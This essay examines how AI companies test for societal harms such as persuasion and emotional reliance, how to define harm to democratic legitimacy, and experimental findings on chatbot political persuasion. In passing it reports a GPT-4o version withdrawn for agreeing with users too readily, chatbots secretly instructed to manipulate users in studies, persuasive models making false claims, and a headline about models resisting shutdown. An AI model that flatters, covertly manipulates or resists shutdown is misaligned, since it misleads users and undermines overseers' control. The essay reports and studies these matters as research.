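Google has tried to make its threshold measurable. A company representative told Axios that its new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). According to Google DeepMind (2026), researchers record participants' views on a subject, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to a conversation with a model, sometimes one explicitly instructed to manipulate them. Afterwards the researchers measure whether participants' views and behaviour have changed. OpenAI's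 criteria require a risk to be measurable, and experiments like these weaken any claim that persuasion doesn't meet that requirement.

### Anthropic's scaling policy and Claude's constitution

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. That scope leaves out most of the societal effects in dispute. The harm might count as catastrophic if a model helped to permanently destroy a country's democracy, but not if it made people trust their parliament a little less or see less of their families.

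The policy has also come to rely less on fixed conditions for continuing development and deployment. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing both if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around a safety roadmap, published risk reports with outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry.

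Anthropic deals with democracy more directly in the constitution for its model Claude, a document it uses in training that describes how Claude should think and behave. The version published in January 2026 tells Claude never to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic's reasoning is that people who grab power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and that AI could remove this check by doing their work. Claude should therefore refuse to take part, as a soldier or official could. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether it remains subject to courts, elections and a free press, and whether the person is acting openly.

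Under the constitution, Claude should also protect people's ability to think for themselves. It should not manipulate them, should offer balanced information on political questions, and should normally keep its opinions on divisive ones to itself. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to.

These instructions cover more of the disputed ground than any of the three companies' frameworks, but Claude applies them one conversation at a time. Claude can refuse to help an official plan a coup, but it has no reason to refuse a resident who wants help with an honest letter to the council, even if 4,999 others have asked for the same thing. Claude would also struggle to notice the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a company that replaces its workers with AI is not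 seizing power illegitimately. The constitution guides Claude's conduct but doesn't set a score that Claude has to reach before release.

### What OpenAI tests for in relationships

OpenAI's system cards show that a company can test for a societal effect without tracking it as a severe risk. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT handles distress, and reported that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65–80%.

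When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, emotional reliance was one of six areas in which it had tested the model's behaviour with users under 18. The others were eating disorders, self-harm, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI trains Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. It also trains the model to encourage teenagers who may need help to talk to parents, teachers or other trusted people. The model should not encourage an exclusive or dependent relationship with users of any age. Astra scored better than its predecessor in all six areas, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

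OpenAI warns that these tests use unusually hard cases, so the scores do not show how often things go wrong in ordinary use. The tests also measured the model with its protections for teenagers switched on. Those protections depend on OpenAI knowing or predicting that a user is under 18. If 10 million teenagers used ChatGPT and the company recognised 90% of them, ChatGPT would treat the other million as adults, and the scores would not apply to them.

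These model-level evaluations check whether Astra tells a lonely teenager to call a friend, but not whether the teenager calls. A model could pass every time and still lead its users to go out less because they enjoy talking to it.

Political effects are less prominent in the card. The under-18 tests and the simulated mental health conversations have their own headings, but no heading in the chapters on model safety, health and hallucinations mentions political even-handedness or persuasion. Some of the difficult prompts in the card's general benchmarks may still be political. A month later, OpenAI's card for two smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), listed another test, MentalHealthBench. OpenAI's published testing has thus expanded most for harms with identifiable victims, much as European legislators acted fastest against fake sexual images.

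### Whether rules without thresholds bind anyone

The companies have a reasonable case for handling many societal effects after release. The same persuasive model can help a charity or a fraudster, and a laboratory test cannot show which will use it more. Once the model is in use, investigators can look for coordinated propaganda and close the accounts responsible. OpenAI's fifth criterion also supports this approach when harm builds up slowly and can be repaired, because the company can then correct its course without delaying a useful product.

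The number of people harmed depends on how quickly the company notices the problem. Suppose a new chatbot makes 200,000 people a month dependent on it. Researchers need six months to gather convincing evidence, and engineers need another three to change the model. By then, 1.8 million people have become dependent. A month-long trial with a few thousand volunteers might have revealed the problem earlier, but only if dependence develops within a month.

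Critics reply that a rule without a threshold binds no one. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI published its new framework, some critics singled out its removal of persuasion. They have a point about OpenAI's own obligations. The company can ban a campaign manager for breaking its rules on political use, but those rules do not say how persuasive a model must be before OpenAI has to withhold it.

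A company can withhold a model without having set a threshold in advance. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI could also withhold a model that teenagers became too dependent on. But a threshold set in advance makes that decision harder to avoid when a competitor has just launched a better model.

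But a company can change a voluntary threshold whenever it chooses, and nobody outside OpenAI had the power to stop it from dropping persuasion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments in another part of the 2025 framework, also said that the update "wasn't strictly required". Because the threshold was a public commitment, outsiders could at least see OpenAI drop it.

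New legal requirements have since led OpenAI to address manipulation again. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit these requirements, which include California's law on advanced AI and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers the four risks that the Code makes compulsory: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so it now assesses manipulation mainly where regulators expect it to. No regulator has put emotional reliance on a comparable list of compulsory risks, and OpenAI tests for it voluntarily.

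## Defining harm to democratic legitimacy

OpenAI can test a chatbot for emotional reliance because it has decided what a bad reply looks like. A company that wanted to test for damage to democratic legitimacy would first have to decide what "legitimacy" means. It can mean a government's right to rule or people's belief that the government has that right, and AI can strengthen one while weakening the other.

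### The right to rule and belief in that right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a matter of belief. He held that a regime is legitimate when the people who live under it accept its authority, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. He thought this belief made a society more stable than self-interest or habit could.

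Many philosophers use "legitimacy" for a standard that a government can fail even when everyone obeys it. A military junta, for example, may have authority in practice without any right to it. John Locke thought that a government needed its subjects' consent. Joseph Raz proposed that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by deciding for themselves. By Raz's test, a very reliable AI system for allocating hospital beds might have some justified authority even though nobody voted to give it any. Democratic legitimacy also requires that citizens have authorised the power and that whoever holds it answers to them.

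Suppose a city replaces its housing officers with an AI system that handles 20,000 applications a year. Applicants hear back in a day instead of four months, and 80% of residents surveyed say they trust the system. But the council never voted on the ranking rules, the supplier keeps them secret, and nobody can appeal. Then a new council publishes the rules and opens an appeals office, which overturns 600 decisions in its first year. Newspapers report the mistakes, and trust falls to 60%. The system now has a better claim to its authority, but fewer people trust it. An assessor who looked only at the survey would conclude that the reforms had done harm.

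The political theorist David Beetham offered a way to connect the two meanings. He argued that power is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs, not because they believe it is legitimate. If the city's residents think that public decisions should be open to appeal, the secret system fails Beetham's test even though 80% of them trust it. Researchers could therefore survey people about what a fair system needs, then check whether the system has it.

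Citizens' belief in their government's legitimacy still matters, because even a legitimate government will struggle to govern if its citizens think it is illegitimate. But an assessor should report that belief separately from legitimacy itself.

### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists also divide legitimacy by its source. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, starts from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and the government's response to it, while output legitimacy comes from policies that work. Earlier scholars had said much less about the process between the two, so Schmidt developed the idea of throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether officials make decisions efficiently and openly, answer for them, and consult organised groups of citizens.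 Schmidt calls this governing "with" the people.

Scholars often assume that good results can compensate for weak participation, and vice versa. According to Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, good procedures (throughput) cannot make up for bad results or for shutting citizens out, but bad procedures can cast doubt on everything else. In the city's housing system, quick answers look like good output, but while the rules stay secret, nobody outside the supplier can tell whether the right families are getting flats.

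A vote can also follow the rules and leave its legitimacy in doubt. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes a hypothetical European referendum in 2029. An AI system finds widespread anxiety about immigration, drafts a law to deport undocumented migrants, and runs the campaign to collect signatures. Invented personas of mothers, soldiers and factory workers then argue for the law across thousands of online forums, and it passes with 58% of the vote. Citizens signed the proposal and voted for the law, but the invented personas had misled them about what other citizens thought.

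The fictional scenario's harsh law makes it easy to confuse dislike of the result with an objection to the campaign. A fake crowd that won a vote for a new park would have corrupted the input just as much. Losing sides also have a motive to claim that voters were fooled. A usable definition therefore has to rest on something both sides could check, such as the number of fake accounts, rather than on the result.

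### Whether a loss of legitimacy is a harm

Defining harm as a setback compared with a baseline is what philosophers call a comparative account. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives a formal version, in which an event harms a person overall if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world where the event did not occur, meaning a world as much like ours as possible apart from that event. The amount of harm is how much better the person's life would have gone without the event. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), an announcement of a paper by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, describes comparative accounts as dominant, although the paper criticises them.

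A family that misses out on a flat because of a ranking error is plainly worse off. The referendum case is less clear. If an honest campaign would also have won, with 54%, the same law would have passed, so the fake crowd may have left nobody worse off. Its organisers still seem to have wronged the voters they deceived. Philosophers illustrate such harmless wrongs with a stranger who slips into someone's house, naps in the bed and leaves. The stranger had no right to be there, even though the owner loses nothing and never finds out.

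Harding and Kirk-Giannini remark that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit the language of harm, and this applies to cases like these. In their example, explaining an AI system's decision to a person it affected may help that person understand or challenge the decision without making the system any less harmful in future. They still count distortions of the democratic process as a subject for AI safety, because they allow one piece of research to belong to several fields. Someone could study a secret housing system both for the errors it makes and for whether anyone should have the power it gives.

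Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, explains why good results alone do not justify power. One person has power over another if they can significantly affect that person's interests, options or beliefs. Such power limits people's freedom, puts some above others, and can prevent a society from governing itself. These objections apply even when the powerful do good. The good may outweigh the objections, but answering them fully requires the right people to use power in the right way and for the right purposes. Lazar thinks people who work on making language models "safe" tend to consider only the purposes.

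During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple designed the system that contact-tracing apps needed to work well on most smartphones. Health officials could have traced more contacts if the apps had fed into their records, but this would have created a central database of who had met whom. The companies chose a design that protected privacy and ruled out such a database. Lazar doesn't say whether this was the better choice, but he objects that the companies should not have been the ones to make it.

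Whether the companies harmed anyone depends on the baseline. People may well have been better off than they would have been with no contact-tracing apps, but they lost the say they would have had if elected governments had made the choice. Someone who accepts only the first comparison can still agree with Lazar that the companies lacked authority, but would have to call this a wrong rather than a harm.

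Comparative accounts also have trouble when several events would each have been enough to cause the same damage. Suppose two groups release separate forgeries, either of which would have made a candidate lose the election. On a comparative account, neither group made voters worse off, because the other forgery would have done the same damage. Some philosophers reply that the two acts harm people together, even though neither does alone. For AI, this means assessing the combined effect of all the forgeries before asking how much difference any one developer could have made.

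Lazar points out that power can also be tiny over each person but large over the group. Suppose 2 million voters are evenly split between two candidates, and a chatbot raises each voter's chance of choosing one of them from 50% to 50.5%. That candidate can expect to win by 20,000 votes. Hardly any voter could show that the chatbot had changed their mind, but whoever controlled it would probably have decided the election.

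Such cases can still count as harms if people have an interest in governing themselves. Applicants who can no longer appeal have then lost something even if every decision was correct. But if any objection to how someone uses power can become a "lost interest", the word "harm" no longer excludes anything. A reasonable limit is to count a loss only if someone can name something practical that citizens could otherwise do and now cannot. The secret housing system passes this test if residents could previously ask an officer for reasons and challenge them. The contact-tracing design passes only if governments would otherwise have made the decision. If not, Lazar's objection is still serious, but it concerns who should hold power, which a safety assessment is poorly suited to settling.

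### Collective self-determination

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define the danger in terms of citizens' capacity for collective self-determination, which has a social and a political side. On the social side, citizens must be able to form, dispute and revise their views without systematic distortion. On the political side, institutions must be able to take in those views, turn them into decisions and answer for the results. AI poses a risk to collective self-determination if it damages either side or weakens the connection between them.

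They describe government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, citizens vote, protest, sue and write to officials. In the processing stage, parliaments, courts and agencies weigh what they receive and decide. In the feedback stage, these bodies announce and explain their decisions, and citizens use what they learn when they next vote or complain. Like Schmidt's categories, the loop comes from the political scientist David Easton's work, but it has feedback where Schmidt has output. A government that housed everyone well but never explained its choices would do well on Schmidt's output and badly on feedback.

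AI can break the connection between stages even if nobody cheats. Officials have often treated a careful, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares about the issue and knows something about it. Once everybody can get such a letter from a chatbot, officials may misjudge what the public wants, even if every letter comes from a real resident and says something true.

This definition fits legitimacy as the right to rule better than legitimacy as public belief in that right. Under it, a fall in trust is mainly a warning sign, but it becomes part of the harm when it leaves people less able to reach shared judgements or act on them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also acknowledge that consultations favoured organised and wealthy groups long before AI. The baseline for harm should therefore be the flawed institutions people would have had without AI, because any real government falls short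 of an ideal one.

### Seven ways the loop can fail

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven failure modes and consider how each relates to alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers or users intend.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Would better alignment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | People rely on similar models, and public debate loses variety | Partly, but current methods contribute to the problem |
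| Belief reinforcement | Assistants harden the views that each user already holds | Partly, but current methods contribute to the problem |
| Congested bureaucracy | Officials receive more AI-written material than they can read | No |
| Epistemic flood | Content becomes much cheaper to produce than to check | Only for the most blatant deception |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can verify how an AI system reached a decision | Partly, by making its explanations more reliable |
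| Normative centralization | Governments adopt a developer's values along with its model | Not by itself, since the model is doing what its developer intended |
| Power concentration | Institutions depend less on citizens and more on AI providers | No |

Congested bureaucracy, epistemic flood and power concentration would persist however well developers aligned their models. The town council's unread letters are an example of congestion. Institutions can defend themselves, but each defence has a drawback. If an agency uses AI to sort its post, sorting errors affect who gets heard. If it introduces complicated forms or a paid fast lane, people with more time and money get through more easily.

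An epistemic flood does similar damage to public knowledge. In January 2024, automated calls with a clone of President Biden's voice urged an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. The calls cost almost nothing to make, but investigators in several states had to trace them. A well-aligned model would refuse to imitate the president, but it would still help people publish large amounts of plausible material, which journalists would need time to check even if most of it were true.

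Power concentration builds on the argument that governments may stop listening to citizens whose work they no longer need, even if every AI system obeys its owner. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that AI could weaken citizens economically, politically, militarily and in the contest of ideas at once. In the past, when the rich captured a government, citizens could sometimes resist through popular movements and the threat of unrest.

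Alignment methods contribute to the two failures of belief by narrowing the ideas that models express and making the models too agreeable. One experiment cited in the draft found that language models could copy many writing styles but still produced less varied ideas than people did. The greater worry is that fewer ways of describing a problem will reach public debate, rather than that everyone will adopt one ideology. If 50 councils ask the same assistant how to reduce congestion and 45 receive a plan about parking, residents could argue over parking charges without anyone mentioning buses.

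Competition may push companies to build more inventive models, particularly for science. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that this will help much in government offices or law firms, where people often prefer safe and consistent wording.

An assistant can reinforce people's differing beliefs even as it leads them to frame an issue in the same way. It might teach two neighbours to see congestion as a parking problem while making one surer that charges should rise and the other surer that they should fall. An assistant with a long memory can keep adapting to a user for years. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it agreed with users too readily, which shows that the problem is real and that a company can reduce it. The wider effect is less certain, since research on social media found that earlier fears about "filter bubbles" were exaggerated. For reinforcement to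 damage a whole society, assistants would have to displace sources that expose people to disagreement, long-term memory would have to become common, and companies would have to gain more from pleasing users than from correcting them.

Normative centralization occurs when alignment works as the developer intended. A health ministry that buys a model also gets the developer's decisions about which requests to refuse and which views to treat as reasonable. Claude's constitution, for example, sets out criteria for recognising legitimate power, but no electorate approved them, however sensible they are. A ministry can often adjust a model, but many ministries lack the staff to do so. Models that anyone can download and adapt could reduce this reliance on developers, though they still need scarce computer chips, and somebody still has to choose the values. In some experiments, representative groups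 of citizens have drafted constitutions for AI models, and the resulting models did about as well on safety as those with developers' own rules and showed less bias.

Better alignment would help most directly with unauditable authority, but it would solve only part of the problem. A model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, and researchers are trying to close that gap. Even if models' explanations were perfect, the number of decisions and secrecy would still be obstacles. If a system decides a million benefit claims a year and an auditor can properly review 500, checking just 1% of the claims takes 20 auditors. And while a court can question a caseworker under oath, a supplier may be able to keep its model out of court as a trade secret.

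This classification depends on what "alignment" means. If it means doing what a developer intends, normative centralization is a side effect of successful alignment. If it means serving the people a model affects, imposing a developer's values on them is a failure of alignment. Under either definition, showing that a model follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests is not enough to show that it is harmless to democracy.

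Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that all seven failures are already visible to some degree, but their evidence is uneven. Their main example of an overwhelmed office did not depend on AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many public records requests that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff away from running elections. This shows how easily requests can overwhelm an office, but not how often AI has been the cause.

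### Other lists of democratic risks

Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, classify risks by what democracy loses instead of by where the loop breaks. These risks include the loss of personal autonomy, unfair treatment, unequal power, authoritarian rule and damage to public debate. They treat unequal power and its use for repression as separate risks, which is useful because one company can dominate AI in a country whose government does not censor anyone.

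They also list seven ways that AI can help democracy, including translation and easier access to public information. A comparative definition of harm needs both lists. The AI that produces more letters than a council can read may also let a resident with poor English write to the council for the first time. An assessor who counted only the unread letters would miss that benefit.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose seven categories of harm, including surveillance, electoral misinformation and the exclusion of whole communities from democratic life. They would give risky systems an Incident Severity Score that takes account of different groups' views, and let safety committees shut down the worst systems. They have yet to test the score on past failures, and they concede that it may not capture the erosion of civic trust or of the habits of public debate, which are among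 the effects that people in this dispute most want to measure.

The lists classify the New Hampshire calls differently. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give them as an example of epistemic flood. Mentxaka and colleagues could classify them as damaged public debate and lost autonomy, and Sahoo and Chhawacharia could classify them as misinformation and malicious interference. An assessor who added up scores across overlapping categories would count the same calls twice. Mentxaka and colleagues reduce this risk by giving each case a primary label, with secondary labels for its other effects.

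The council's letters fit one of the seven failure modes exactly. Their nearest match in Sahoo and Chhawacharia's list is "systemic democratic fragility", which could cover almost any unexpected effect. A list based on mechanisms is more useful for finding out what to repair, while a list based on values is better for explaining to the public what is at stake. Neither list measures how much damage AI has done, and Mentxaka and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested their framework against evidence.

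### A template for a usable definition

A phrase such as "undermining democracy" is too vague for a safety assessment. The assessor needs to know whose interest is at stake, what the baseline is, how AI does the damage, what evidence would reveal it, and whether anyone could undo it. For unauditable authority in the city's housing system, before the reforms, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer |
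|---|---|
| Whose interest? | The 10,000 applicants whom the system turns down each year, and residents who want to hold the council to account |
| What baseline? | The old process, in which an officer recorded reasons and a reviewer could check them against the file |
| What mechanism? | The supplier keeps the rules secret, and reviewers cannot confirm that the system's explanations are its real reasons |
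| What indicator? | The share of rejected applicants who receive reasons that an independent reviewer can confirm from the records |
| How reversible? | For new applications, within months if the city still has trained staff. For old ones, perhaps never if the system kept no records |

The indicator measures accountability, not trust. If the share of rejected applicants who receive reasons that a reviewer can confirm falls from 90% to 35% after the city introduces AI, 5,500 fewer people a year will receive such reasons.

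The AI system may not be responsible for the whole change. Mentxaka and colleagues point out that a causal claim needs a specified intervention, an outcome, a comparison and defensible assumptions. Suppose a similar city kept its housing officers but cut their budget, and its figure fell from 90% to 80%. If the first city would have followed the same path without AI, then AI accounts for 45 percentage points of its 55-point fall, or 4,500 people.

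Reversibility depends partly on choices the city makes at the start. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public bodies record the information each decision used, the model version and any uncertainty. Without such records, a later council could restore appeals for new applicants but could not reopen old cases.

The template also keeps accountability separate from accuracy. Suppose an audit finds that the housing officers wrongly turned down 400 families a year and that the AI system wrongly turns down only 300. A hundred more families get the homes they should have, but far fewer of the 300 can find out that they were wrongly turned down.

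## Measuring effects on political beliefs and trust

Researchers who study AI's effect on political opinions mostly run experiments, because there are no records of why voters change their minds about a candidate. By contrast, an auditor can count from the city's files how many housing applicants were given reasons for a decision.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants rate how far they agree with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to two groups. One group talks with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, while the control group talks with a chatbot about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards, everybody rates the statement again.

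Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any large difference between them at the end should come from the conversation. Suppose both groups start at 40, and the group that had the conversation ends at 53 while the control group ends at 42. The effect is 11 points rather than 13, because people who never discussed the statement also moved 2 points. If the researchers ask again a month later and find the groups at 46 and 42, 4 of the 11 points have lasted. Many people may have moved a little without crossing the middle of the scale, so an 11-point effect doesn't mean that 11% of people switched sides.

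### What chatbots achieve in paid conversations

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 900 people with either GPT-4 or another participant for a short debate on subjects such as school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education, political affiliation and a few other details. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who had no such details. If 40% of people who debated a human finished above a certain point on the agreement scale, an 81% increase in the odds would raise that share to about 55%.

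The researchers originally concluded that GPT-4 did better with the personal details than without them. In September 2026 they fixed a calculation error and withdrew that conclusion, because the difference was no longer statistically significant (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Author Correction*, 2026).

Larger experiments suggest that personalisation adds little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. In the accepted version of the paper, the persuasive effect was 8.5 points without information about the participant, and using that information added an average of 0.43 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive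 than a generic one.

Instructions and training made more difference. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also built a system that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. It raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger OpenAI model. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without getting past a big company's safeguards.

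Chatbots can also persuade people more than ordinary campaign material does. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In one, a campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. Conversations with chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. The video lasted at most a minute, so some of the gap may reflect the extra time people spent with the chatbot.

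Chatbots can be more persuasive than skilled people in conversation. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

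Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 British adults and found that a conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. Measuring only opinions would therefore miss a chatbot's ability to mobilise one side's supporters.

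Changing voters' minds about presidential candidates is a harder test, because most voters already have firm views about them. David Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before real elections. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in Science News, reports that the conversations moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. The American part of the study involved more than 2,000 adults, according to Scientific American, and took place before the 2024 election between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the American participants shifted by nearly 4 points out of 100, well below the effects on views about single policies.

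Most of the persuasive effect wears off. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to their participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A conversation in the week before an election is therefore a much bigger concern than one several months earlier.

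### Facts, falsehoods and persuasion

The most persuasive chatbots were often the least accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, which they compared with professional human fact-checkers, to rate 466,769 claims from the conversations. It rated 81% as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive set-ups, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. In the average set-up it made 5.6, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

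Falsehoods do not seem to explain why the chatbots are persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people. The later study with debaters and canvassers found that the number of claims mattered most, whether or not they were true. Participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones, and the share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought the other side had lied. A developer might therefore make a chatbot more truthful without making it much less persuasive, as long as the chatbot can find enough true claims to make.

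Telling a model to use more facts doesn't always increase its effect. Chen and colleagues found that this instruction slightly increased the effect of models from three companies but reduced that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

### What happens when nobody has to talk about politics

Nearly all the participants in these studies discussed politics because researchers paid them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.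 The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One open conversation moved them by 0.49.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The chatbot's remarks were also brief. Among people who did encounter its argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.09 points.

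Users in the treatment group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. If a company made its chatbot argue harder to get a larger effect, it would probably lose more customers.

A small effect on everybody can still outweigh a large effect on a few. Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions as an imaginary ballot, on which covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. If the 1-point estimate is right, a biased chatbot used by a million voters would change 10,000 votes. If 2% of those voters instead had an openly persuasive conversation, it would change 4,200. But the 1-point estimate is very uncertain, and its range includes no effect. Participants also had to hold at least ten conversations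 a week to get paid, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would usually have.

Company tests such as Google's are therefore incomplete, because they measure how far a model can manipulate someone once they are talking but not how often such conversations happen. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections and voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. These shares may grow. LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 British adults that found increasing use of AI as a source of political information.

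### Correcting false beliefs and improving arguments

AI's ability to change minds can also do good. *Just the Facts* (2026) combines three experiments in which people talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Compared with control groups, their belief fell by 13 to 17 points out of 100. But other researchers have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

AI can improve political discussion without changing people's positions. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which the person could accept, edit or ignore. The other person then rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views, but their own opinions on policy stayed the same.

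*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) studied hostility between parties using a GPT-4.1 chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue. As the title indicates, hostility fell when the chatbot's views differed from what people expected of its party. A chatbot that poses as a member of the other party and agrees with someone may increase mutual tolerance more than one that wins the argument.

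### Whether people accept decisions made with AI

Other experiments measure how people feel about AI in government. They measure whether citizens believe a government is legitimate, which is separate from whether it actually has the right to rule.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied 1,198 people in Britain. Each read three short descriptions of how the government might handle taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some, human officials did the work. In others, AI did it and brought clear benefits, and some of those versions added a paragraph about a drawback. Trust in government rose from 3.21 on a seven-point scale with human officials to 3.71 with beneficial AI. But people also felt more strongly that they were losing control over important decisions:

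| What participants read | Sense of lost control (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 4.50 |
| The same, but the government comes to depend on AI | 5.43 |
| The same, but people may be unable to challenge decisions | 5.36 |
| The same, but the AI's reasoning is hard to inspect | 5.43 |

Reading about any one of the three drawbacks also lowered trust below its level with human officials, and about two-thirds of the people who read about one wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success" because an efficient system wins trust at first, then loses it as people learn what they have given up.

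The experiment supports the second half of that prediction less firmly than the first. No version described the drawbacks of human officials, such as long delays or appeals that achieve nothing. People who read about both kinds of failure might have reacted less sharply to the AI. The participants were also responding to a few paragraphs rather than to years of dealing with a tax office.

People may be more comfortable when a person keeps the final say. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a German experiment in which people consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate but objected less when AI supported human decision-makers. The Living Library's *Democracy by algorithm?* describes a survey in Britain and Japan that found the same preference about parliaments. Resistance to handing decisions over to AI was especially strong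 in Britain.

AI may also help people accept decisions they dislike. Political scientists call this acceptance "losers' consent", and elections depend on it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy and a display shows those experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. All 181 participants saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who used the display saw the process as more legitimate and said they understood other people's perspectives better. The result is encouraging, but such a display might be just as effective at making an unfair process seem legitimate.

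### Fake calls and AI-made advertising

Real elections rarely have a control group. The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire did not go to a randomly chosen group of voters, so it is hard to say how many people stayed home because of them. If the calls kept 1 in 100 of the estimated 25,000 recipients from voting, 250 people missed the primary because of a lie. That would harm those voters even if it did not change who won.

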